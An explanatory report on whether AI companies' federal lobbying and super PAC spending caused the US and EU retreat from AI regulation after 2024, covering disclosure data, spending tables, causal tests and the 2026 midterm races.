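# AI industry lobbying and political spending as a cause of the retreat from AI regulation after 2024

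## What was the retreat from AI regulation, and how could lobbying be shown to have caused it?

From January 2025 the United States withdrew, delayed, weakened or blocked much of the AI regulation that officials had adopted or proposed in 2023 and 2024, and the European Union moved to loosen its own rules. Over the same period AI companies and their investors spent record sums on lobbying and elections, much of it in favour of lighter rules. This spending may have caused some of the decisions. A new president, rivalry with China, the economic stakes of AI and new evidence about its dangers were also factors in those decisions, so separating the effect of the money from theirs requires care.

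AI regulation was limited when the retreat began. The main federal measure in late 2024 was Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden had signed in October 2023. It required developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) to share safety test results with the government (Loesel, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, 2026). *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, counts only two principal categories of regulation for companies in the whole order. Congress had passed no general AI law, though *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites a tracker that lists over 150 AI bills from the Congress of 2023 and 2024. The states had done more. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of state AI laws at over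 131 by 2024, up from one in 2016. Colorado's AI Act, which targets discrimination by algorithms, was among the most ambitious. The EU's AI Act, broader than any of these, had entered into force in August 2024, but most of its duties had yet to take effect.

### The steps to be explained

Many of the American steps concern preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. A moratorium here means a proposed fixed-length ban on making or enforcing state AI laws.

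- 20 January 2025: President Donald Trump revokes Biden's AI order on the first day of the new term.
- 23 January 2025: A further order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), starts a review of all actions under Biden's order and commissions an action plan within 180 days.
- July 2025: The Senate strips a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill.
- 23 July 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan, which tells agencies to limit AI funding to states with burdensome AI rules.
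- August 2025: Colorado postpones its AI Act.
- November 2025: The European Commission proposes to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs an order against state AI laws.
- December 2025: New York's governor signs a law on frontier models after legislators agree to rewrite it.
- June 2026: Two members of Congress, one from each party, publish a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

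The December order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is the most elaborate of the federal steps. It gives the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list lose part of their federal broadband money, as far as the law allows. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so this one also directs two presidential advisers to draft a bill that would preempt conflicting state laws. The fight was still going on a year later. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a privacy group that had contested every federal preemption move since December 2025.

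The retreat was partial and uneven. The Action Plan, which AGORA reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), kept federal work on testing models and on understanding how they reach their outputs. California and New York passed rules for developers of frontier models while the federal government was trying to stop the states from regulating. In June 2026, federal oversight partly returned. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a voluntary scheme for early government access to frontier models. Ten days after Trump signed that order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models out of public use. Any theory that money simply buys less regulation must also explain these federal actions.

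### The channels of influence

Lobbying, in the narrow sense, is paid contact with officials. US law requires those who lobby the federal government to file quarterly reports, known as lobbying disclosures, which list the sums spent and the bills and agencies involved. The reports do not record what a lobbyist said to whom, or whether it worked.

Companies may not give directly to federal candidates, but they may give to a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate that spending with candidates. Uncoordinated spending for or against a candidate is called an independent expenditure. Super PACs must name their donors, but a 501(c)(4) group, a non-profit that may campaign on issues, generally does not have to. When such a group gives to a super PAC, the public may see the group's name but never learn who originally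 gave the money.

AI money in elections supports both lighter and stronger regulation. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that AI investors and executives launched in August 2025, wants light, uniform federal rules. Its rival, Public First, is funded largely by the AI company Anthropic and supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards. Proof that political money changes AI policy would therefore not show whether it had weakened or strengthened regulation on balance.

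Trade associations lobby for many firms under one name, which lets a company press for a position without publicly endorsing it. Think tanks supply arguments. Some take money from the industry and some would hold the same views without it, and readers often cannot tell which. Companies can also go to court, as Elon Musk's xAI did to challenge Colorado's law. The Justice Department then intervened in the case, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Companies can also try to influence public opinion. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, mentions a documented case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site devoted to discrediting critics.

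Think tanks, non-profits and academics also try to shape the rules, according to *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected AI risks. The industry differs from them because it is the party to be regulated, and too much influence on its part can lead to regulatory capture, the steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry. The classic statement comes from the economist George Stigler, who concluded in 1971 that regulation is, in general, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Dickinson, who quotes Stigler, explains how this happens with an argument from another economist, Mancur Olson. A favourable rule brings large gains to a few firms, so each has good reason to fight for it, while the costs are spread so thinly over the public that hardly anyone fights back. Capture need not be corrupt, according to *A Framework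 for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) describes a cultural form of it, in which an industry's ideas come to dominate the thinking of officials.

The term "capture" fits the events of 2025 imperfectly. The industries Stigler described wanted regulation because it could keep competitors out. Dickinson also worries that the largest AI firms will shape any new rules to suit themselves, and argues for writing fewer rules for that reason. Capture can therefore lead to more rules or fewer, and a retreat from regulation is not in itself evidence of it. Calling a policy captured also implies a judgment about whether it serves the public, which is a separate question from what caused it. People who disagree about whether Biden's order was a mistake can still agree on whether lobbying ended it.

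### What "explains" means, and four tests

Industry money caused a decision only if the decision would have been different without it. A later or milder decision counts as different, but the standard is still hard to meet. A company can ask for a change, pay for a campaign and get exactly what it asked for without having had any effect, if officials meant to make the change anyway. Causation is even harder to show for laws that never passed, which make up a good part of the retreat. Most bills fail in every Congress, so the failure of an AI bill during a lobbying campaign is weak evidence that the campaign caused it.

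Nobody can rerun 2025 without the lobbyists. There are, however, four tests that a claim of influence should face.

One test is whether the money came before the decision. Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of taking office, as he had promised during the campaign. Leading the Future did not exist until seven months later, so it cannot have caused the revocation or the Action Plan. *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which revoked the order, cancelled 78 of Biden's actions at once, including ones on COVID vaccination for federal workers and sanctions over the West Bank. This suggests that Trump's motive was to undo his predecessor's work and had little to do with AI. The industry may still have had some influence, since technology donors had backed Trump in 2024, before the decision. Timing is better at ruling causes out than at establishing them, and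 it can't rule them out completely because politicians can respond to money they expect to receive.

If political spending drives the retreat from AI regulation, more spending should bring more retreat. June 2026 is an awkward case for this prediction. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), the technology industry had "bet heavily" on Trump and on a hands-off policy, then faced a proposed vetting system for AI models that left some in the industry yearning for Biden-style regulation. That is the opposite of the expected response, but I would not call it a refutation. Companies spend most when they feel most threatened, so spending and strictness could rise together even if every dollar softened the rules a little.

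Lobbying and political spending can also be tested as causes by checking whether regulation fared differently in places, or on issues, that attracted less money. British law caps election spending, and Britain has nothing like the American super PACs. Yet *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reports that the government elected there in 2024 promised to regulate the development of frontier AI and had not yet done so at the time of writing. Frontier regulation can therefore stall without American-style election money. Companies also lobby in London, so Britain offers little evidence about the effect of lobbying itself. Issues within one country allow a closer comparison. The December 2025 order, for example, bars its own draft bill from preempting state laws on child safety. The industry may have pressed less hard on those laws, or the attention that voters and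 the press pay to child safety may have protected them, and the exemption alone can't show which explanation is right.

Tracing compares the draft of a policy, the changes requested and the final version, and the June 2026 order is an unusually clear case. A May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new frontier model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials pushed for 14 days, and the signed order allows 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final limit was therefore 60 days shorter than the draft's, out of the 76 days requested. According to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026), Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, the former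 White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders. This is about as strong as public evidence of influence gets. However, it most directly shows the effect of access, and a president may take a former adviser's call for reasons that have little to do with lobbying budgets.

Most evidence that lobbying shaped policy is weaker. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* notes that the White House asked for public comments before writing the Action Plan and received over 10,000. With that many comments, almost any sentence in the plan will match someone's request, so a match is weak evidence of influence. Industry praise for the finished plan is even weaker evidence, because companies would have liked a plan of this kind whether or not they influenced it. The American Presidency Project, an online archive, holds a collection of such endorsements,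 in which the head of the software company Box calls the plan "quite strong".

### Why there is no percentage

The evidence cannot show what percentage of the retreat industry money caused. To separate causes, statisticians need many cases in which the causes vary independently. The list above has only nine entries, with at least five possible causes, several of which arrived or strengthened together in early 2025.

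Some of the nine entries are also connected, so they aren't nine separate cases. The order of 23 January 2025 commissioned the Action Plan. The idea of using federal money to discourage state AI laws appears in the moratorium, which originally applied to states that wanted funds for AI infrastructure, as IPWatchdog explains in *Trump AI Plan Would Penalize States with Regulations Deemed Burdensome* (2025). The same idea appears in the Action Plan, three weeks after the moratorium failed, and in the December order. If lobbying introduced that idea, its three appearances should be counted as one success.

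More data would not make it possible to assign lobbying a percentage share of every decision, because percentages make sense when causes add up, and political causes often do not. Suppose a bill fails because the governor already has doubts and the industry also campaigns against it, and both were needed to stop it. The bill would have passed without either one, so each explains the whole result, and the shares add up to 200 per cent. If either one would have been enough, the bill would still have failed without the other, so by the same reasoning each explains nothing. The tests can support a rougher judgement about each decision, namely whether the money was probably decisive, probably helped or probably made no difference.

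## How much do AI companies spend on federal lobbying?

Seven of the companies with the most at stake in AI policy (Meta, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) together reported spending about $78 million on federal lobbying in 2025. US law does not require them to disclose how much of that went to AI or to opposing AI rules, so outsiders cannot tell. Journalists and advocacy groups have tried to measure AI lobbying by counting lobbyists or by adding up lobbying firms' fees or companies' entire lobbying budgets. These methods produce different estimates of how fast lobbying grew after the retreat began, which matters for judging whether lobbying caused it.

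### What a disclosure contains

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June is an example of a quarterly disclosure under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. The filer gives a single good-faith estimate of its lobbying expenses for the quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000, and chooses one of three accounting methods. One method uses the Act's definition of lobbying and the other two use definitions from tax law, so two companies that do the same work can report different sums.

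After the sum, the form has a separate page for each broad subject. Anthropic filled in seven, on computers, science, defence, health, consumer safety, energy and labour. On each page the company describes the topics and bills in its own words, lists the chambers and agencies its lobbyists contacted, and names the lobbyists and any recent government jobs they held. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the previous quarter lists one lobbyist who had handled Senate relations for the White House until January 2025, and another who had worked for a member of the House until January 2026.

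The subject pages have no field for spending. Anthropic's pages show that it lobbied on "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards" and on AI in health care, but not how much it spent on either. Companies also don't have to state their positions. Anthropic's second-quarter report lists the AI OVERWATCH Act, which concerns export controls, but doesn't indicate whether the company wanted the bill to pass.

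Outside lobbying firms register separately for each client and report what that client pays them. Fierce Government Relations' *Lobbying Registration* (2025), for instance, covers the firm's work for Anthropic from November 2025. The total a company reports for itself should already include these fees, so adding the two together counts the same money twice.

Much of what companies do to influence policy does not appear in these reports, which cover only federal lobbying. Munis (2026), in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*, gives the example of Illinois, where OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills on frontier developers. The form has no line for think-tank grants, advertising or election spending. Spending on advice about how to approach officials can also stay private. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* describes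 a defence company, TurbineOne, that pays the lobbying firm Forbes Tate for help with its message on AI. Forbes Tate has not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so nobody has to disclose the fees. A seat on a government advisory body doesn't count as lobbying either. In 2026 the White House appointed Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to an AI council that already included Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the investor Marc Andreessen, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

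A company's disclosed total therefore includes more than its federal lobbying on AI rules, but leaves out some of its spending on influence.

### Counting lobbyists

The longest consistent series comes from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that wants stricter AI rules. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, searched House disclosure data from 2020 to 2025 for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centres and a few related terms such as "large language model". Anyone who reported such work at least once in a year counts as an AI lobbyist for that year.

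| Year | AI lobbyists | Change on previous year | Share of all federal lobbyists | Clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | | 11% | 315 |
| 2021 | 1,269 | −3% | 10% | 283 |
| 2022 | 1,332 | +5% | 11% | 304 |
| 2023 | 2,210 | +66% | 17% | 594 |
| 2024 | 3,101 | +40% | 24% | 821 |
| 2025 | 3,570 | +15% | 26% | 1,024 |

By this count, the number of AI lobbyists grew fastest before the retreat. The annual total rose by 2,238 between 2022 and 2025, and 79 per cent of that rise had happened by the end of 2024. Lobbying could therefore have contributed to the retreat, since most of these people were already at work when Trump took office. But the number of AI lobbyists more than doubled over 2023 and 2024, when Biden signed the AI order and state AI laws multiplied, which is evidence against the idea that more lobbying means less regulation. Proposals for new rules probably attracted many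 of the lobbyists.

The slowdown in 2025 depends partly on what is counted. The table counts a lobbyist with five AI clients only once. Tanglis and O'Grady also counted every pairing of a lobbyist with a client, and found 1,672 pairings in 2022, 3,555 in 2023, 4,792 in 2024 and 6,110 in 2025. The total grew by about 113 per cent in 2023, 35 per cent in 2024 and 28 per cent in 2025, but the increase in 2025 (1,318 pairings) was slightly larger than the one in 2024 (1,237). Clients kept hiring in 2025, more often choosing lobbyists who already worked on AI for someone else.

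The number of lobbyists who mentioned data centres rose from 74 in 2023 to 153 in 2024, then by 165 per cent to 406 in 2025, the first year of the retreat. Tanglis and O'Grady point out that these figures are an undercount, because a lobbyist who writes "energy infrastructure" may well be working on data centres. But the increase is weak evidence of a campaign against safety rules, since companies that build data centres have other reasons to lobby, such as getting enough electricity.

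A keyword search can also overstate AI lobbying, because the table counts every lobbyist in full, however small a part of the job AI was. After ChatGPT made AI familiar to the public in late 2022, lobbyists also had good reason to write "AI" for work they would previously have called something else. The head of one lobbying firm told Bloomberg Government that "Every client has AI embedded now". Some of the jump in 2023 may therefore reflect a change in wording, but nobody has worked out how much.

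Companies and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 pairings in 2025, or 82 per cent. Unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients made up the rest. These figures support the claim that officials who discuss AI hear mainly from business. Tanglis and O'Grady go further, concluding that the surge of mostly corporate lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI", but their count can't establish that because it doesn't record what any client asked for or got.

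"Business" here is much broader than the AI industry. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63), Meta (55) and the tax software company Intuit (51). Walmart had 28, as many as Nvidia. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had enough to appear on the study's list of top clients. Software and services companies accounted for under a third of the corporate pairings. The rest came from hospitals, banks, carmakers, film studios and others, which may be the AI companies' customers or opponents.

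### Counting dollars

Using a similar keyword search, Bloomberg Government found that Washington's lobbying firms took in almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, including $37.2 million in the last quarter, 38 per cent more than a year earlier. It puts the total at nearly $300 million since the start of 2023 and almost $420 million since 2019. These totals imply averages of about $30 million a year from 2019 to 2022 and $85 million a year in 2023 and 2024.

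Fees were therefore still rising fast in 2025, when growth in the number of lobbyists had slowed to 15 per cent. If fees are the better measure, the retreat and the boom in lobbying overlap more than the table suggests, but fees paid late in 2025 cannot explain decisions that Trump made in January of that year. The fee total also leaves out the companies' in-house lobbyists, and it counts a firm's whole fee from a client even if AI was one subject among many. The search terms were also broad, and included robotics, graphics chips and smart glasses.

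Another approach is to add up everything reported by a chosen list of companies, as Issue One, which campaigns to reduce the role of money in politics, does each quarter. Its *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) gives $20 million for the first three months of 2026, for 11 technology companies and their leading trade associations. The July analysis gives $41.8 million for the first half of the year, up 10 per cent on the first half of 2025. (Its subheading gives that sum for April to June alone, but the average of about $230,000 a day fits only a six-month period.) These totals cover lobbying on every subject, and the list includes Snap, X and TikTok's owners, whose main concerns are not AI. The list also changes. Minkin (2025) gave Issue One's figure for the first nine months of 2025 as $50 million, but for seven companies, so comparing it with the 2026 totals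 would produce a false trend.

Totals for single companies are easier to interpret. In the table below, most of the 2025 figures come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Anthropic's 2025 figure comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), except Alphabet's, which comes from Issue One.

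| Company | 2025 ($ million) | April to June 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.29 | 5.99 |
| Amazon | 17.89 | 4.36 |
| Alphabet | 13.10 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 9.36 | 2.69 |
| Nvidia | 4.9 | 1.25 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | nearly 3 | 1.2 |

Annual figures like these are easy to attach to the wrong year, so they are worth checking against the quarterly reports. Axios reported that Meta spent $8 million in the first quarter of 2025 and $5.8 million in the second (Axios, 2025), $5.8 million in the third (*Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025), and $6.5 million in the fourth (*Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again*, 2026). These add up to $26.1 million, close enough to the annual figure of $26.29 million that rounding could explain the difference.

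Small differences between sources are usually due to which legal entities they include. Google alone reported $3.57 million for the second quarter of 2026, while its parent, Alphabet, reported $5.3 million across several subsidiaries. OpenAI's for-profit company and its non-profit arm reported separately in 2025.

Lobbying spending has grown fastest at the specialist AI companies. Anthropic's four reports for 2024, as listed by the tracking site LegiList, add up to $720,000. It spent $3.1 million in 2025 and $3.53 million in the first half of 2026. *AI companies spend record sums on Washington lobbying* (Taffe, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent $1.76 million in 2024, nearly $3 million in 2025, and $2.22 million in the first half of 2026. Among the older technology giants, Amazon and Microsoft spent slightly less in 2025 than in 2024. Meta spent about $19 million in the first nine months of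 2026, a little less than in the same months of 2025. That includes $5.9 million in the third quarter, which *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports was the most of any large technology company.

AI companies' lobbying spending jumped again in the third quarter of 2026, though the exact size of the increase is uncertain. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the government watchdog POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million combined, 23 per cent more than in the second quarter and 61 per cent more than a year earlier. That implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the three companies' own totals for that quarter add up to $4.42 million. POGO may have added the fees that outside firms reported, which would count some money twice. Its growth rates are still informative if it used the same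 method throughout, but its total is not comparable with the others.

If the industry had paid for an all-out push on the moratorium, which Congress debated in the second quarter of 2025, its lobbying spending should have risen that quarter. Anthropic's rose from $360,000 to $910,000, and Axios reports that the company lobbied on the AI provisions of the budget bill. OpenAI's for-profit company spent $60,000 more, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz spent $140,000 more. But Meta spent $2.2 million less and Nvidia $320,000 less, so the five together spent less than in the previous quarter. This is a crude check because a company can move its lobbyists from one bill to another without spending more. Meta's spending also fell between the first and second quarters of 2026, so the 2025 drop may be seasonal.

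These measures cannot be added together. A dollar that Meta paid an outside firm for AI work in early 2025 can be counted in Bloomberg Government's $130 million, Meta's $26.29 million and Issue One's $50 million for the first nine months of that year. Tanglis and O'Grady's figures are counts of people, and no public record gives the cost of each person.

### Compared with revenue and other industries

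These are small sums for companies of this size. The news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Anthropic, üçüncü çeyrekte yaklaşık 17 milyar dolar gelir elde etti* (2026) reports the revenue figures in Anthropic's stock-market filing. Subtracting third-quarter revenue from the nine-month total gives $16.28 billion for the first half of 2026 and $1.17 billion for the first half of 2025. Between those periods, Anthropic's federal lobbying spending almost tripled while its revenue grew about fourteenfold, so the amount it spent on lobbying per $1,000 of revenue fell from about $1.09 to 22 cents.

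Nvidia's case shows that lobbying spending is a poor measure of what a company has at stake. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* estimates that the US ban on advanced chip exports to China cost Nvidia $50 billion in lost sales, roughly ten thousand times what it spent on lobbying in 2025. Trump relaxed the ban in July 2025. Nvidia had spent $620,000 on lobbying in the quarter just before, its lowest of the year, and its spending tripled only afterwards. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump several times that year. Such meetings add almost nothing to a lobbying total, so a company's access to officials can grow while its reported spending falls.

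Other industries spend on a similar scale. According to The Next Web, seven large technology companies spent $21.25 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, while the eight largest US defence contractors spent $19.68 million. The AI start-ups are still minor spenders within the technology lobby. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million, less than the $4.18 million from Lockheed Martin alone. Meta spent more on lobbying in 2025 than any other company, but healthcare companies as a group outspend technology companies.

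### What the companies lobby about

The largest companies lobby on many issues besides AI safety rules, as they did before 2023. In the second quarter of 2025, Amazon's subjects included satellites, telehealth and music licensing, and Meta's included misinformation, digital trade and children's safety online. Counting all of Meta's $26.29 million as spending against AI regulation would therefore greatly overstate that spending.

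The chip companies lobby mainly on exports. Nvidia lobbied on semiconductor trade and export controls, and AMD lobbied on the Chip Security Act. Anthropic also lobbies on export controls, including a bill that would make US chipmakers offer their products to American buyers first. The AI companies face equally well-funded lobbies on copyright. The Recording Industry Association of America, which represents record labels, spent $1.9 million lobbying on copyright, AI and trade in the second quarter of 2025, more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on all their lobbying. Record labels want stronger protection for their music, so part of what Bloomberg Government counts as AI lobbying is for tighter rules.

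Data centres bring companies that have little to do with frontier models into lobbying. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that in the last quarter of 2025 Amazon listed "grid modernization" among its lobbying subjects and Oracle listed power generation for AI data centres. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, spent $420,000 in the first quarter of 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Some of this work never appears in lobbying reports. Tanglis and O'Grady describe how a former chairman of the federal energy regulator represents the coalition in meetings of PJM, which runs the wholesale electricity market for all or part of 13 states.

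Not all of the money is against regulation, although POGO quotes the head of a group that campaigns for AI safeguards as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic, the main funder of Public First, accounted for more than 60 per cent of what the two leading AI start-ups spent on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. Its reports also list commercial interests, such as energy, health care and government contracts, so it is impossible to say how much of its lobbying budget went towards safeguards.

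The timing of Anthropic's increases suggests that some of its lobbying was self-defence. In the first quarter of 2026, the company was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, and it reported lobbying on defence procurement and "acceptable use policy". It reported spending $1.56 million that quarter, more than four times as much as a year earlier (Anthropic, 2026). Its spending rose to $1.97 million in the second quarter, when the Commerce Department acted against its models. That quarter it also added the Commerce and Treasury departments to its list of government contacts, which in the first quarter had consisted of Congress and the White House.

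## What did the AI super PACs spend, and did it change who won?

AI super PACs spent about $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterm elections, far more than in any earlier election. There is little evidence that the money changed who won. Much of it went to candidates who would probably have won anyway, and in close general-election races the AI groups' candidates lost more often than they won. The money may still have influenced politicians who feared becoming targets, but that effect is much harder to measure.

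*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) takes its $79 million spending figure from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The figure includes spending by both sides of the dispute over AI rules, so it overstates the spending against regulation.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Its largest donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm invests in OpenAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and the Brockmans gave $25 million between them. Smaller donors include the investor Ronald Conway, the AI search company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir.

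The lead committee passes most of its money to two others, Think Big, which spends on Democrats, and American Mission, which spends on Republicans. A third, Building the Future, supports candidates who favour data centres and began running ads only in mid-October 2026. The network also has a 501(c)(4) group, Build American AI. According to Tech Influence Watch's *Leading the Future*, the super PACs spent $37.6 million across 50 races. Half of that supported Republicans, 28 per cent supported Democrats, and 22 per cent opposed a single Democrat, Alex Bores of New York.

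Working with both parties caused political problems. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* reports that some saw a new pro-Trump group, Innovation Council, as a solution to Leading the Future's support for Democrats. Innovation Council pledged $100 million for the midterms, according to The Nation (2026).

The network's ads often had little to do with AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one for Chris Gober, a Republican running for a House seat in Texas, that called him a "MAGA warrior". Its closest reference to AI was a mention of technology investment to "defeat China". Voters who saw the ad could not have known that it was part of a dispute over AI rules, so Gober's victory is not evidence of what they thought of those rules.

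Leading the Future announced that it had raised $125 million. The Campaign Legal Center (2026) repeats that figure in a complaint accusing Think Big and American Mission of hiding whom they pay. But Leading the Future's filing for 2025 showed only $50.3 million. The dates of the donations explain part of the gap. Andreessen and Horowitz gave their first $25 million in August 2025 and the Brockmans gave theirs in September, which accounts for nearly all of the $50.3 million. Andreessen and Horowitz's other $25 million arrived in February 2026. An announcement can also include pledges, which a super PAC doesn't report until it receives the money.

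The announced figure also covers the whole network, including Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) group. Such groups do not have to reveal even their total income until they file an annual tax report, as Transformer explains. If the $125 million included the February donations as pledges, about $50 million still does not appear in the super PAC's filings. Some may have gone to Build American AI, and some may never have arrived. In April 2026 the network claimed more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but its super PACs have reported raising only $80.8 million in all. The filings are the better guide to what the network could spend on federal candidates.

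### Public First and Meta

Public First started a few months after Leading the Future, to oppose it. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead the network. It copies its rival's structure, with Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans and a 501(c)(4) parent, Public First Action. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. By the end of June, the organisers said they had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

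*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) reports that Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending its money on elections. Even so, Anthropic's money can pay for the non-profit's other work, which leaves more of its remaining funds for elections. By the end of September, Public First Action had given Jobs and Democracy PAC about $15.4 million, roughly three-quarters of what the PAC had raised, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*. The public cannot tell who originally gave most of that money.

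Anthropic's staff also gave to the super PACs under their own names. Tech Influence Watch's *Public First* lists $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and about $2.2 million from five employees.

For much of the campaign, the groups that wanted stricter rules spent more than their opponents. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg 2026, Fortune) reports that the pro-regulation groups had spent nearly $28 million by late June, against $22 million from groups such as Leading the Future. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future would probably not exist if Anthropic had not pushed for state AI laws. If he is right, political spending was partly a response to regulation, as much of the growth in lobbying seems to have been.

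Meta built its own super PACs for state politics. It put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project to fight state AI bills, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker, also lists a $20 million committee for California and smaller ones for Texas and Illinois. By June the two large committees were dormant, and Meta's committees had spent only $1.9 million between them. Meta and Google also fund another group that works on California's legislative races, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). The $79 million total excludes this money because it leaves out all state races.

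### The crypto model

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network, and shares a strategist with it. Fairshake raised a very large fund, backed friendly candidates in both parties and attacked candidates who wanted strict crypto rules. The size of the fund was part of the strategy, because a politician who knows about it may change position before Fairshake spends anything.

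This seemed to work in 2024. Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat and crypto critic, lost his Senate seat after Fairshake spent heavily on the race. Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate", and Brian Armstrong, the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". Fairshake also claimed that 91 per cent of its candidates had won.

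However, a super PAC can easily get a high win rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one spends $100,000 on each of 80 candidates who are certain to win, and $2 million on each of 10 candidates with an even chance.

- If the money has no effect, the super PAC can expect to win 85 of the 90 races, or 94 per cent.
- If the money raises each close candidate's chance from 50 to 60 per cent, it can expect to win 86, or 96 per cent.
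- If it loses all ten close races, its win rate is still 89 per cent.

The super PAC spent $20 million of its $28 million on close races, but its win rate would be nearly the same whether or not its spending changed who won.

Fairshake's results in 2026 look much like this. A spokesman said the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counted 84 of 92, and found that Fairshake had won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Picking at random would have given about nine wins in those 18. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million backed losers, and Brown returned to the Senate despite $64 million of crypto money on the other side.

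Leading the Future's first victories were similar. American Mission spent $747,550 on Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann, another Texas Republican whom Trump had endorsed. Both won their March 2026 primaries with more than half the vote, which Texas requires to avoid a run-off. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* concludes that "their races were never close".

Money spent on a safe candidate may still buy influence, because a future member of Congress may remember who helped and take the donor's call. Win rates cannot measure that influence, since the candidate was going to win anyway.

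### The New York primary

The largest AI election fight was over New York's 12th congressional district, a heavily Democratic seat in Manhattan that the party's primary usually decides. Alex Bores, a state legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models, entered the primary in October 2025. In November, Leading the Future chose him as its first target. Its first recorded spending on the race was $118,350 on 10 December, according to Transformer's *All Activity*.

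Bores lost in June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won 39 per cent of the vote in a field of five. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also campaigned on AI safety.

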